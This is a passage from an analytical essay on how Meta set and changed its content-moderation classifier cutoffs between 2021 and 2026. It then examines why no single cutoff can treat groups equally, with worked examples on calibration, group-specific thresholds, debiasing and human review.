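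The review, published in September 2022, found that Meta's software detected potentially rule-breaking posts at a much higher rate in Arabic than in Hebrew, according to the digital rights group SMEX. This alone doesn't prove over-blocking, because the true rates of rule-breaking might have differed. But Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic and none in Hebrew, and IFEX, a network of free-expression groups, quotes BSR as blaming the under-enforcement in Hebrew largely on this gap. Palestinians were therefore harmed both by closer checks on their own posts and by the software missing more of the Hebrew posts inciting violence against them.

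Human reviewers didn't reliably correct the software's mistakes. The Intercept (2022) reports from the review that Meta may have sent Arabic posts to reviewers who didn't understand the dialect. When Meta wrongly removed a post, its author could also receive a "false" strike. Enough strikes made the author's later posts less visible, so each wrongful block could harm the author more than the last.

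Some errors did not involve scores. An outsourced worker put the hashtag #AlAqsa on a block list because an armed group has "al-Aqsa" in its name, according to the Georgetown Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users*. Al-Aqsa is also the name of one of Islam's holiest mosques. BSR found no intentional bias but several kinds of unintentional bias. Lawfare reported that Meta agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, said it was assessing six, and declined one.

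### October 2023: hiding comments at 80%, 40% and 25%

After Hamas attacked Israel on October 7, 2023, hateful comments surged on Instagram. Meta normally hid a comment when its software rated it at least 80% likely to break the rules. The company lowered this cutoff to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories, according to a letter US senator Elizabeth Warren sent Mark Zuckerberg that December, which cited the *Wall Street Journal*.

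Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that Meta's first change worked in Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt, but violent comments kept coming from the Palestinian territories. A Meta spokesperson said that more comments there broke the rules, so the company had to lower the cutoff further to get the same results as elsewhere.

Muslim employees objected in an internal forum. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner et al., 2023) quotes one employee as writing that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed".

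Meta wanted readers in each region to see similarly few hateful comments, while its employees wanted the same rule to apply to every speaker. Different regional cutoffs may be defensible in principle, but with the ones Meta chose, it hid a harmless comment that scored 0.3 if the author was in Ramallah and left it visible if the author was in Cairo.

If the scores were calibrated, the cutoff formula implies that Meta went from treating a wrongful block as four times as bad as a miss to treating it as one-third as bad, a twelvefold change within weeks.

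A more charitable explanation is that a classifier whose scores were accurate in peacetime may give scores that are too low when hate becomes much more common. Suppose the odds that a comment was hateful rose fivefold while the classifier kept scoring comments as before. The last column of the table shows the true chance, in that case, that a comment scoring exactly at the cutoff was hateful.

| Cutoff | Where it applied | Judgment it implies if scores were calibrated | True chance of hate if the odds rose fivefold |
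|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Normal setting | A wrongful block is 4 times as bad as a miss | 95% |
| 40% | Parts of the Middle East | A miss is 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful block | 77% |
| 25% | Palestinian territories | A miss is 3 times as bad as a wrongful block | 63% |

Under this assumption, the 40% cutoff was about as demanding as the 80% cutoff had been before the war, so Meta had hardly changed its standard there. The fivefold figure is invented, though. Ynetnews mentions a five- to tenfold increase in comments, but if harmless comments grew as fast as hateful ones, the odds didn't change.

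The classifier's weakness in Palestinian Arabic counts against the 25% cutoff. Schechner and colleagues report that Meta's tools parsed the dialect poorly, and BSR had warned a year earlier that Meta's Arabic classifiers were probably less accurate for it. The lower cutoff may therefore have hidden many harmless comments for each extra hateful one it caught.

The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* reports that Instagram hid one comment consisting only of the three flags and others containing only hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Readers could still click to see the comments. Meta said it hid the flag emoji only in contexts that broke its rules. Nobody has shown that the lower cutoffs caused these cases.

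The lower cutoff helped people who would otherwise have read hateful comments, including both Palestinians and Israelis. It protected them less from hate in Hebrew, because a cutoff only affects comments that a classifier scores. The *Journal* reported that Meta had built a Hebrew classifier after the BSR review but admitted internally that it wasn't using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data.

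### Lower cutoffs for removing posts

Separately, Meta lowered its cutoffs for removing content from Israel and Gaza in every language. According to the Oversight Board, the change applied to four sets of rules, on graphic violence, hate speech, incitement, and bullying and harassment. Meta told the Board that it was putting safety first during an exceptional surge of violent content. The Board's decisions don't give the old or new cutoffs.

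The Oversight Board criticised how this worked in two decisions in December 2023. *Al-Shifa Hospital* concerns an Instagram video that appeared to show dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near a hospital in Gaza, with a caption condemning the attack. Meta's software removed the video without human review under a rule against showing internal organs. The user appealed, and the software rejected the appeal, again without human review, because a classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

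Once the Board took up the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs. Even if it showed them, Meta said, the video should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user was raising awareness. The Board agreed and said Meta should also have let its software recommend the video to adults. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions, but said this doesn't justify erring towards removing graphic content that documents possible war crimes.

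The case is better evidence about appeals than about cutoffs. The Board says the lower cutoff may have made the problem worse, but if the classifier was highly confident, it might have removed the video under the old cutoff too. An appeal to the same classifier can correct very little, because the classifier repeats its original error. A milder action would have helped more, but Meta's software apparently couldn't put a warning screen on graphic videos that condemned violence.

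The other case involved a video of an Israeli woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her. Meta had banned images of identifiable victims during the attack to protect hostages' safety and dignity. It later allowed them for purposes such as raising awareness, but at first only for accounts on a special list. The Board thought the ban was a reasonable starting point but said Meta should have relaxed it sooner. The error in this case came mainly from a rule, and it silenced people speaking up for Israeli hostages.

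Meta tried to limit the damage from its emergency measures by not adding a strike to a user's account when its software removed a copy of a video that staff had already judged to break the rules. The Board thought this helped but wasn't enough. On December 11, more than two months after the attack, Meta still hadn't restored the old cutoffs.

Meta's public figures can't show how many errors the lower cutoffs caused. In the first three days after the attack, it removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic, according to JURIST's *Meta announces measures to curb disinformation and violence amid renewed Israel-Hamas conflict* (2023). That total includes both correct decisions and mistakes, and it would have risen even if Meta had changed nothing, because people were posting more violent content.

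### Evidence from people who lost posts

Human Rights Watch (2023) asked users to send evidence of any censorship of posts about Israel and Palestine, whatever viewpoint the posts expressed. It published the request in English, Arabic and Hebrew on Instagram, X and TikTok. By November 28 it had reviewed 1,285 emailed reports, and it found some public cases itself. It left out cases with too little evidence and screened for posts that might incite violence or discrimination. Of the 1,050 cases that remained, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved support for Israel.

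This is strong evidence that Meta wrongly suppressed many peaceful posts, but it doesn't reliably show the ratio between the two sides. People chose whether to respond, and those who followed or trusted Human Rights Watch may have been more likely to do so. The organisation acknowledges that its cases don't necessarily reflect the overall distribution of censorship.

The cases also provide little evidence about the regional cutoffs, because most of the posts were in English and they came from more than 60 countries, many of them outside the region where Meta had lowered its cutoffs. Human Rights Watch puts much of the blame on Meta's rules against praising or supporting "dangerous" organisations and on its heavy use of automation. In more than 300 cases, users couldn't appeal.

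7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group that passes users' complaints to Meta, has a longer series of data. Cristiano (2026) analysed 3,520 of these complaints for the group in *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025*. Before October 7, 2023, Meta acknowledged wrongly removing content in 14 of the cases that 7amleh appealed (0.8%). Afterwards, it did so in 248 (23%).

Cristiano concludes that Meta's moderation became less accurate during the war. That is plausible, but Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. The number of posts Meta restored would be a useful check, but the study's summary gives two conflicting totals, 926 and 347. As with the Human Rights Watch cases, people chose to submit these complaints, so we can't use them to calculate an error rate for all Palestinian users.

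### January 2025: a higher bar for removal

In January 2025 Meta moved its cutoffs in the opposite direction. Kaplan, who had helped turn down the broader plan in 2020, announced that Meta would require much higher confidence before its software removed content. It would focus automated searches on illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. For less severe violations, Meta would generally wait until a user reported the post.

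Kaplan said Meta made the change because it was making too many mistakes, and estimated that one or two in every ten removals might be wrong. Zuckerberg acknowledged that the company would catch less harmful content but said it would also remove fewer innocent people's posts. Waiting for reports also gives targets more work, because someone has to see an abusive post and report it before Meta will act.

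In its report on the first quarter of 2025, Meta said enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of everything users viewed on Facebook, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta called these increases small and attributed them partly to people sharing more such content.

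The large fall in wrongful blocks doesn't mean that Meta's decisions became more accurate. A company that removes half as many posts will make about half as many wrongful removals even if its software is no better. The figures also show only a slight rise in harm, but Meta loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January, so some attacks on LGBTQ people and immigrants stopped counting as violations and could no longer add to the measured prevalence of hate.

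A low average can also hide a lot of abuse aimed at a few users. Suppose that 0.07% of views are of bullying, and that half of those views are by the 1% of users whom bullies target most. If all users view the same amount of content, about one in 29 things those targeted users see is bullying.

In June 2025, the advocacy groups UltraViolet, GLAAD and All Out published a survey of about 7,000 users of Meta's platforms in 86 countries. One in six said they had experienced gender-based or sexual violence on the platforms, and 77% felt less safe expressing themselves freely. The groups opposed Meta's changes and didn't survey a random sample, so the percentages don't apply to users in general. The survey also doesn't show how much of the harm began after January, but it does show that many targeted users felt less safe, a change that Meta's averages barely reflect.

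### 2026: replacing human reviewers

Meta next planned to change how it reviews content. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It said it would use each system only once that system consistently did better than existing methods, and that people would still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to grant an appeal from someone who had lost an account.

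In one early test, AI caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also says the AI systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. But most of Meta's examples involve scams, impersonation and stolen accounts, where the right decision depends less on dialect or who is speaking than it does for hate speech.

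*Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that AI was already doing half of Meta's content review by June. Meta wanted AI to take over more than 90% of the review work for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a *Financial Times* report described in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026). This target is a share of the work, although Hutchinson's headline presents it as a share of staff.

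In November, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the transition was a mess. According to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), they complained that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down legitimate posts. They also said that "skeleton teams" were left to fix the errors and that users found it harder to get help, even if they knew someone at the company.

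Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. If that is right, the systems make fewer errors of both kinds than the reviewers they replace. Meta didn't say which languages it tested, how it defined a mistake or who decided the correct answers.

Both accounts could be true. In an invented example, human reviewers make 900 mistakes in English and 100 in Arabic, while AI makes 670 in English and 200 in Arabic. The total falls by 13%, from 1,000 to 870, but mistakes in Arabic double. An employee who handles Arabic complaints would see moderation get much worse.

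The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). That is about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the takedowns it learns about, and the figures don't show how many were wrong or whether AI made the decisions.

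### What Meta would need to measure

These episodes show that Meta can change its cutoffs within days and for a single region, and that it has been willing to accept more wrongful blocking at some times and more missed harm at others. They don't show whether any of the changes did more good than harm, because something else changed each time. A war began just before Meta lowered its cutoffs in 2023, and when it raised cutoffs in 2025, it also rewrote its hate rules. A simple comparison of removals before and after can't separate the effects of the cutoffs from those of the other changes.

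Meta could find out much more if it kept the scores. For 2023, it could draw a random sample of comments from the Palestinian territories that scored between 25% and 80%, which it hid only because of the lower cutoffs. People fluent in the dialect could label them without seeing the scores. Meta could then estimate how much harmless speech the lower cutoffs hid and how much hate they kept from its targets. The same test on comments from Israel and Lebanon would show whether Palestinians had more harmless comments hidden for each hateful one. For 2025, Meta would have to judge posts from before and after January by the same definition of hate and report the results by targeted group.

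## Can one cutoff treat every group equally?

One cutoff cannot treat every group equally by every reasonable standard. Equal treatment could mean that everyone faces the same cutoff, that the system makes errors at the same rate for each group, or that a block is equally likely to be right for each group. If one group's messages are harmful more often than another's, no classifier that makes mistakes can meet all three standards at once.

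### Four standards and one example

A single cutoff blocks every message whose chance of being harmful exceeds the same value, whichever group it comes from. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) calls this single-threshold fairness and defines it by the true chance, which may differ from the classifier's score. Other standards are equal false-positive rates, equal miss rates, and equal precision, which means that the same share of blocked messages was harmful in every group.

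Suppose groups A and B each write 1,000 messages, and 10% of group A's messages and 5% of group B's are harmful. The classifier catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful messages blocked | 80 | 40 |
| Harmless messages | 900 | 950 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 45 | 47.5 |
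| Precision | 64% | 46% |

The two groups have the same error rates, but more than half of the blocks in group B are wrongful, compared with about a third in group A. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives a cutoff with 90% precision overall and 70% for a minority group as an example of possible bias. The table shows that such a gap can also arise when the classifier has the same error rates for both groups.

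Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links these quantities:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − miss rate)

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the base rate (the share of a group's messages that are harmful) and PPV is the precision. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates have to differ. To bring group B's precision up to 64% while still catching 80% of its harmful messages, the system would have to cut its false-positive rate to 2.4%:

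(0.05 / 0.95) × (0.36 / 0.64) × 0.8 ≈ 0.024

Harmless messages in group A would then be about twice as likely to be blocked as those in group B. The system can't avoid this difference by catching more of group B's harmful messages instead, because with a false-positive rate of 5%, it would have to catch 169% of them.

This conflict became well known through a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who didn't reoffend, the tool rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its high-risk ratings were equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equal precision ruled out equal error rates.

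Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone picks a cutoff. They wanted scores to be calibrated within each group. They also wanted harmful messages to have the same average score in both groups, and harmless messages to have the same average score in both groups. (They wrote about people, but the mathematics is the same.)

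The example shows why this fails. If the scores are calibrated, the average score must equal the base rate, which is 0.10 in group A and 0.05 in group B. Call the average score of harmful messages h and that of harmless messages k:

0.10h + 0.90k = 0.10

0.05h + 0.95k = 0.05

Unless the base rates are equal, the only solution is h = 1 and k = 0, a perfect classifier, so every imperfect classifier breaks at least one of the three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a classifier can come close to meeting all three only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

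### Base rates depend on the labels

The theorem treats the base rates as given, but in moderation they come from annotators' labels. Annotators gave milder ratings to tweets in African American English (AAE) when they knew the dialect, so Sabadin and colleagues conclude that part of the problem lies in the annotation rather than the tweets.

Suppose that half of the 100 messages labelled harmful in group A are actually harmless, and annotators misread them because of their dialect. Both groups then have a true base rate of 5%. If the system blocked 80% of the misread messages, as it did with the others labelled harmful, it wrongly blocked 85 of group A's 950 harmless messages. The group's false-positive rate is then 9%, compared with 5% under the original labels, and its precision is 32%, compared with 64%. An auditor who used the original labels would report equal error rates and better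 precision for group A, but the group actually has a higher false-positive rate and lower precision than the other group.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call biased labels perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning. For example, arrest records can overstate the risk posed by people in heavily policed neighbourhoods. Researchers can partly avoid this by predicting arrests for violent crime, which seem less biased than drug arrests. Moderation has no obvious equivalent, because whether a message is offensive depends on how people interpret it.

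### Separate cutoffs or one standard of risk?

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) propose giving each group its own cutoff so that error rates match. Their weaker standard, equal opportunity, matches error rates only among people who deserve the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan. In moderation, those people are the writers of harmless messages, so equal opportunity means equal false-positive rates. On the invented platform from earlier sections, cutoffs of 0.5 for the standard variety and 0.8 for the dialect achieved this, with a false-positive rate of 2% for both groups.

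Their stricter standard, equalized odds, also requires equal miss rates. Each cutoff produces a pair of error rates for each group, and two groups may have no useful pair in common. The software then has to choose at random between two cutoffs for some groups, so chance determines whether a message that scores between them is blocked.

Hardt and colleagues show that equalizing the odds can give results no better than the classifier's performance for the worst-served group. By the earlier estimate, cutoffs that balance PolyGuard's two errors would give error rates of about 21% in English and 44% in Arabic. To equalize the odds at that balance, a deployer would have to raise both English rates to about 44%, which wouldn't help Arabic speakers. Hardt and colleagues argue that the requirement still gives companies a reason to improve the classifier for the worst-served group, because the classifier's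 errors now hurt the company too.

Deployers can already use this approach with little code. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) describes a free tool from the Fairlearn project that finds a separate cutoff for each group and meets the chosen fairness standard exactly, though often with much lower accuracy.

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a single cutoff on the best available estimate of risk. Suppose courts should detain any defendant with at least a 25% risk of committing a violent crime. In data from Broward County, Florida, equalizing false-positive rates with the least overall harm would require cutoffs of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper assigns these figures to the opposite groups, but its argument that the cutoff for white defendants would be too strict works only this way round.) Courts would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk but release a Black defendant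 with a 30% risk. If violence mostly hurts people in the offender's own community, the higher cutoff for Black defendants would also leave Black residents less safe, so both groups could be worse off.

Corbett-Davies and Goel also doubt that unequal false-positive rates show that a classifier works badly for one group. In the same data, predictions ranked Black defendants slightly more accurately than white defendants (an AUC of 0.76 versus 0.75), even though Black defendants had a much higher false-positive rate. They could equalize the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the AUC fell to 0.57, barely better than chance. A company under pressure to equalize false-positive rates could therefore do so by making its classifier worse.

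In the later version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) go further and argue that formal fairness rules typically lead to policies that are strongly Pareto dominated, meaning roughly that everyone concerned would prefer some available alternative. This argument seems less convincing for moderation. If abuse written in a dialect mostly targets outsiders, a higher cutoff benefits dialect speakers but exposes outsiders to more abuse, so the two groups have no reason to prefer the same alternative. The argument is stronger where speakers and targets belong to the same community.

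### When scores run too high for a dialect

When scores are miscalibrated, the case for one cutoff still holds for risk, but not for raw scores. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this point about COMPAS, which ignores gender. Women with a score of seven reoffended less than half the time, while men with the same score did so more than 60% of the time. A court that used the same raw score for both would detain some women who posed less risk than men it released. Corbett-Davies and Goel would include gender when estimating risk and then apply one cutoff to the result.

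The same reasoning applies to dialect. Suppose a message in the standard variety that scores 0.8 has an 80% chance of being harmful, but a message in the dialect has to score 0.9 to have the same chance. A deployer who wants to block messages with at least an 80% chance of being harmful can correct the dialect scores and use one cutoff, or leave the scores alone and use 0.8 for the standard variety and 0.9 for the dialect. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that the two procedures are equivalent. Someone who supports a single standard may therefore use different cutoffs for the two groups, but would choose them to equalize risk at the cutoff rather than error rates.

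This kind of miscalibration is easy to overlook because the overall error can be small. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a small classifier on 160,000 news comments and tested it on 20,000. Its calibration error was only 0.013 overall, but it was 0.087 for comments mentioning white people, 0.096 for those mentioning gay people and 0.144 for those mentioning Jewish people. Temperature scaling, the correction that Hu used, couldn't fix errors that varied by group. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because only 83 comments mentioned Jewish people. With so few comments spread over 15 bins, the calibration error would be sizeable by chance even if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

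Recalibration also requires deciding which groups to check. Multicalibration corrects scores within many groups at once, including overlapping ones, but it can overlook groups that nobody specified (*Clustered Calibration*, 2025). *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) reports a test on about 448,000 comments and 13 identity groups. It gives the calibration error of the worst-served group, so a good average can't hide a small group's poor result.

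No such method can correct biased labels, because recalibrating against them preserves the annotators' mistakes.

Calibrated scores can also be unfair because they are too crude. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that judges applicants only by their neighbourhood's average default rate. Its scores are accurate on average, but it rejects creditworthy people in poor areas. A toxicity classifier could have the same flaw. In the Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw studied, about 58% of comments containing the word "gay" were toxic. A classifier that gave all of them a score of 0.58 would be calibrated, and a site with a cutoff of 0.5 would block every one.

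### Who gets which cutoff?

Research on group-specific cutoffs often uses data that records each person's group. For example, *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) tests such cutoffs on credit-card customers grouped by sex and on income data grouped by race. A comment section usually has no such records. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the method of Hardt and colleagues assumes everyone's true group is known.

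A site could infer dialect from the text, but when the group of dialect speakers is small, even a good detector would be wrong about many of the messages it labels as dialect. On the invented platform, speakers of the standard variety write 9,000 harmless messages and dialect speakers write 1,000. A detector that is right 90% of the time for both groups would label 900 messages from each as dialect, so half of the harmless messages given the dialect cutoff would be in the standard variety. The detector would probably also miss people who use only a few features of the dialect, although those features may still raise their messages' harm scores.

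Inferring race would be worse for privacy, which is why Chance and colleagues opposed inferring identity to judge reclaimed slurs. Race is also a poor guide to who writes in African American English (AAE).

Abusers can imitate a dialect once they know it gets a higher cutoff. Someone whose insult scores 0.7 could add a few dialect words so that the site applies the dialect's cutoff of 0.8 and lets the insult through. Regular users may also object when two people post equally risky messages and the site blocks only one, much as Meta's employees objected to its regional cutoffs.

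Raising the cutoff for one group can also expose its own members to more abuse. Suppose that 50 of the platform's 500 abusive messages are in the dialect and that the classifier misses them at the same rate as other abuse. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.8 for the dialect alone prevents 40 wrongful blocks and lets through 15 more abusive messages. Raising it for everyone is a much worse trade-off, preventing 175 wrongful blocks but letting through 150 more abusive messages. Still, if the 15 messages are threats against other dialect speakers, the community might reasonably reject the dialect-only change.

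Setting cutoffs by community avoids guessing who anyone is. *Political Discussion is Abundant in Non-political Subreddits (and Less Toxic)* (2021), a study of Reddit, shows how this could work. It calibrated a classifier for finding political comments separately for political forums and other forums. The study had too little data to do the same for Perspective's toxicity scores, and small communities would often have the same problem.

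A site could also set different cutoffs depending on which group a message mentions, since it can identify the group from the text. But hate against Muslims usually mentions Muslims, so a higher cutoff for messages that mention them would protect harmless discussion of Islam while exposing Muslims to more abuse.

### Shifted scores or poor ranking?

A separate cutoff helps only if the classifier still ranks a group's messages well. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, developed a set of measures at Jigsaw that can show whether it does. The measures don't depend on any cutoff. Three of them are AUCs, each for a different pairing of harmful and harmless comments:

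- Subgroup AUC compares harmful and harmless comments that mention the same group.
- BPSN AUC compares harmless comments that mention the group with harmful comments that don't. A low value means that the group will probably suffer false positives.
- BNSP AUC compares harmful comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value means that the classifier will probably miss abuse that mentions the group.

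If subgroup AUC is high and BPSN AUC is low, the classifier can tell harmful comments about the group from harmless ones but scores both too high. A higher cutoff for that group, or recalibration, could fix this. If subgroup AUC is low, neither will help much.

Borkan and colleagues add two measures, called average equality gaps, that detect smaller shifts. One compares the scores of harmful comments that mention the group with those of other harmful comments, and the other does the same for harmless comments. Each runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and zero means neither set tends to score higher. A value of zero guarantees equal rates for at least one cutoff, but that may not be the one a site uses. None of the five measures detects when a group's scores have the same average as other scores but are more spread out. All five also depend on reliable labels.

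These measures help explain why separate cutoffs worked poorly for two groups in Surana's study. The classifier's error rate was 19.9 percentage points higher for comments that mentioned white people than for comments that mentioned no group. A separate cutoff for comments that mentioned white people reduced the gap only to 19.7 points. For comments that mentioned Muslims, a separate cutoff widened the gap from 9.3 points to 11.2.

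Surana blames a few harmless comments with extreme scores, but poor ranking is a likelier cause. The classifier scored only 0.5% of the harmless comments about white people above 0.9, and its subgroup AUC for comments about white people was 0.76, compared with 0.93 for comments that mentioned Christians. The samples were also small, with 276 test comments about white people and 247 about Muslims, so a cutoff that worked on one sample might not work on the next.

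Dialect can shift a filter's scores or make it worse at ranking prompts by harm. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, the filter NSFW-T scored harmless prompts 0.14 higher on average in African American English (AAE) and 0.23 higher in Chicano English. Higher cutoffs for prompts in these dialects would offset both shifts but would not correct the filter's poorer ranking in Chicano English.

### Debiasing the classifier

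Developers can try to remove the bias during training instead. Besides the balanced retraining described earlier, Surana tested two methods. Reweighting makes comments from small groups count for more, while Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group the classifier currently handles worst. Both improved BPSN AUC for all eight groups, so harmless comments about them were less likely to score higher than real abuse.

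But reweighting also made the classifier more extreme. The share of harmless comments about white people that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 10.4%, and the share for gay people rose from zero to 6.4%. A site that deleted everything above 0.9 would have wrongly blocked far more of these comments after reweighting than before. Group DRO made calibration roughly equal across groups by making it bad for all of them.

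Both methods also shifted some of the harm to targets. BNSP AUC fell for every group with enough data to measure it. With reweighting, it fell from 0.95 to 0.83 for Christians, so more of the abuse that mentioned Christians scored below harmless comments. Subgroup AUC barely changed, so neither method made the classifier better at judging comments about a given group. Surana tested only one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

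Debiasing for dialect has had modest results. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on about 86,000 labelled tweets. An ordinary classifier wrongly flagged 16.8% of harmless AAE tweets. A method designed to reduce the classifier's reliance on dialect lowered this to 16.1%. Training only on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to classify lowered it to 13.7%.

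That improvement didn't clearly carry over to Black users. Among tweets by people who had reported their race, the ordinary classifier flagged 12.6% of those by Black authors and 7.2% of those by white authors. After training on the hardest tweets, the figures were 11.7% and 6.4%, so the ratio between them rose slightly.

Correcting the labels worked better. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 rewrite AAE tweets in the English typical of white users. If a classifier judged the rewrite harmless, they relabelled the original as harmless too. This changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets that annotators had called toxic. A classifier trained on the new labels wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless AAE tweets, and the figures for Black and white authors fell to 10.6% and 6.9%.

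The test probably understates the benefit because its labels were biased. But relabelling can also create misses. The researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and agreed with 84%. If the rest were like these, about 150 tweets that the researchers would have considered toxic became examples of harmless speech. They advise against using GPT-3 this way in practice and recommend finding annotators who speak AAE.

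Later work hasn't settled how well debiasing works. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, written in 2020, Iftimie and Zinn (2025) found that simple methods can reduce the gap, but that their success depends heavily on how researchers built the training data. A newer technique, steering, adjusts a language model's internal activity as it runs. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, steering made models 18 to 24 points more likely to continue AAE text in AAE, compared with at most 10 points for changes to the prompt. It is unknown whether steering would also make harm scores fairer.

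### Sending doubtful messages to reviewers

A site can use two cutoffs for everyone, passing messages that score below the lower one, blocking those above the higher one and sending the rest to human reviewers. On the invented platform, 325 messages a day score between 0.5 and 0.8, and 150 of them are abusive. If reviewers correctly judge 90% of the abusive messages and 90% of the others, the results are as follows.

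| | Wrongful blocks | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 0.5 | 240 | 100 |
| One cutoff at 0.8 | 65 | 250 |
| People review scores from 0.5 to 0.8 | 83 | 115 |

Review gets close to the better result on both errors because reviewers add information that the score lacks. It doesn't require the site to infer anyone's dialect, but it still affects dialect speakers more. About 4% of their harmless messages fall into the band and wait for a reviewer, compared with 1.5% of harmless messages in the standard variety. If the reviewers don't know the dialect and clear only 60% of its harmless messages, wrongly blocked messages from dialect speakers rise from 24 to 36.

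Review also can't catch errors that the classifier makes confidently. When Surana set aside the least confident 30% of the ordinary classifier's verdicts, the error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75%. But it was still 11 percentage points higher for comments that mentioned white people than for comments that mentioned no group. Some of the confident errors were attacks on racism, such as "what the Nazi scum in Charlottesville did", which scored 0.88. With Group DRO, the error rate rose as Surana removed the uncertain verdicts, so reviewers would have been reading the comments that were less likely to be misclassified.

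Another approach is the reject option. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) explains that, in doubtful cases, this method gives the favourable result to the disadvantaged group and the unfavourable result to everyone else. If the doubtful band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the site blocks dialect speakers at scores of 0.6 or higher and everyone else at 0.4 or higher. This amounts to setting group-specific cutoffs, so it has the same problems of deciding who belongs to which group.

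### Why better ranking can reduce both errors

Moving a cutoff only trades one error for the other because the scores of harmful and harmless messages overlap. A better classifier reduces the overlap.

In the example at the start of this section, the system wrongly blocked 45 of group A's harmless messages and missed 20 harmful ones. If the scores form two bell curves of equal width, those error rates imply an AUC of about 96%. Lowering the cutoff until the system missed only 10 would raise wrongful blocks to about 103. A classifier with an AUC of about 99% could miss only 10 with about 25 wrongful blocks, which would leave both speakers and targets better off.

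The fairness standards would still conflict, however. If the better classifier had the same error rates in both groups, its precision would be 78% in group A and 63% in group B, a gap of 15 points instead of 18.

Providers can sometimes reduce the differences in error rates between groups without a more accurate classifier. Several models may be about equally accurate overall but make different errors, and *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) gives an efficient way to find the one whose false-positive or miss rates differ least between two groups. Choosing that model reduces accuracy only slightly, but the provider still needs reliable labels for each group.

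A classifier that ranks better on average may not rank better for every group, as the large Qwen3Guard's results in Arabic and romanised Hindi showed. A deployer should therefore compare two classifiers' AUC within each group it serves before choosing between them.

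## Should each deployment choose its own cutoff, or should one standard apply?

Deployers should choose their own cutoffs for most kinds of harm, because the damage an error does depends on who uses the service and why. A common standard makes more sense for the most serious harms and for measuring errors. Without common measurements, a deployer can defend its over-blocking as a local norm, and the people it blocks often can't challenge that claim.

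### Three services and two kinds of harm

Suppose a children's game, a support forum for survivors of sexual abuse, and a news site's comment section each have calibrated scores for what their own rules forbid. Each service weighs wrongful blocking against missed harm and calculates its cutoff from those weights.

| Service | Cutoff for sexual content | Cutoff for insults |
|---|---|---|
| Children's game | 0.05 (a miss is 19 times as bad as a wrongful block) | 0.33 (a miss is twice as bad) |
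| Survivors' forum | 0.9 (a wrongful block is 9 times as bad as a miss) | 0.2 (a miss is 4 times as bad) |
| News comments | 0.5 (the errors are equally bad) | 0.8 (a wrongful block is 4 times as bad) |

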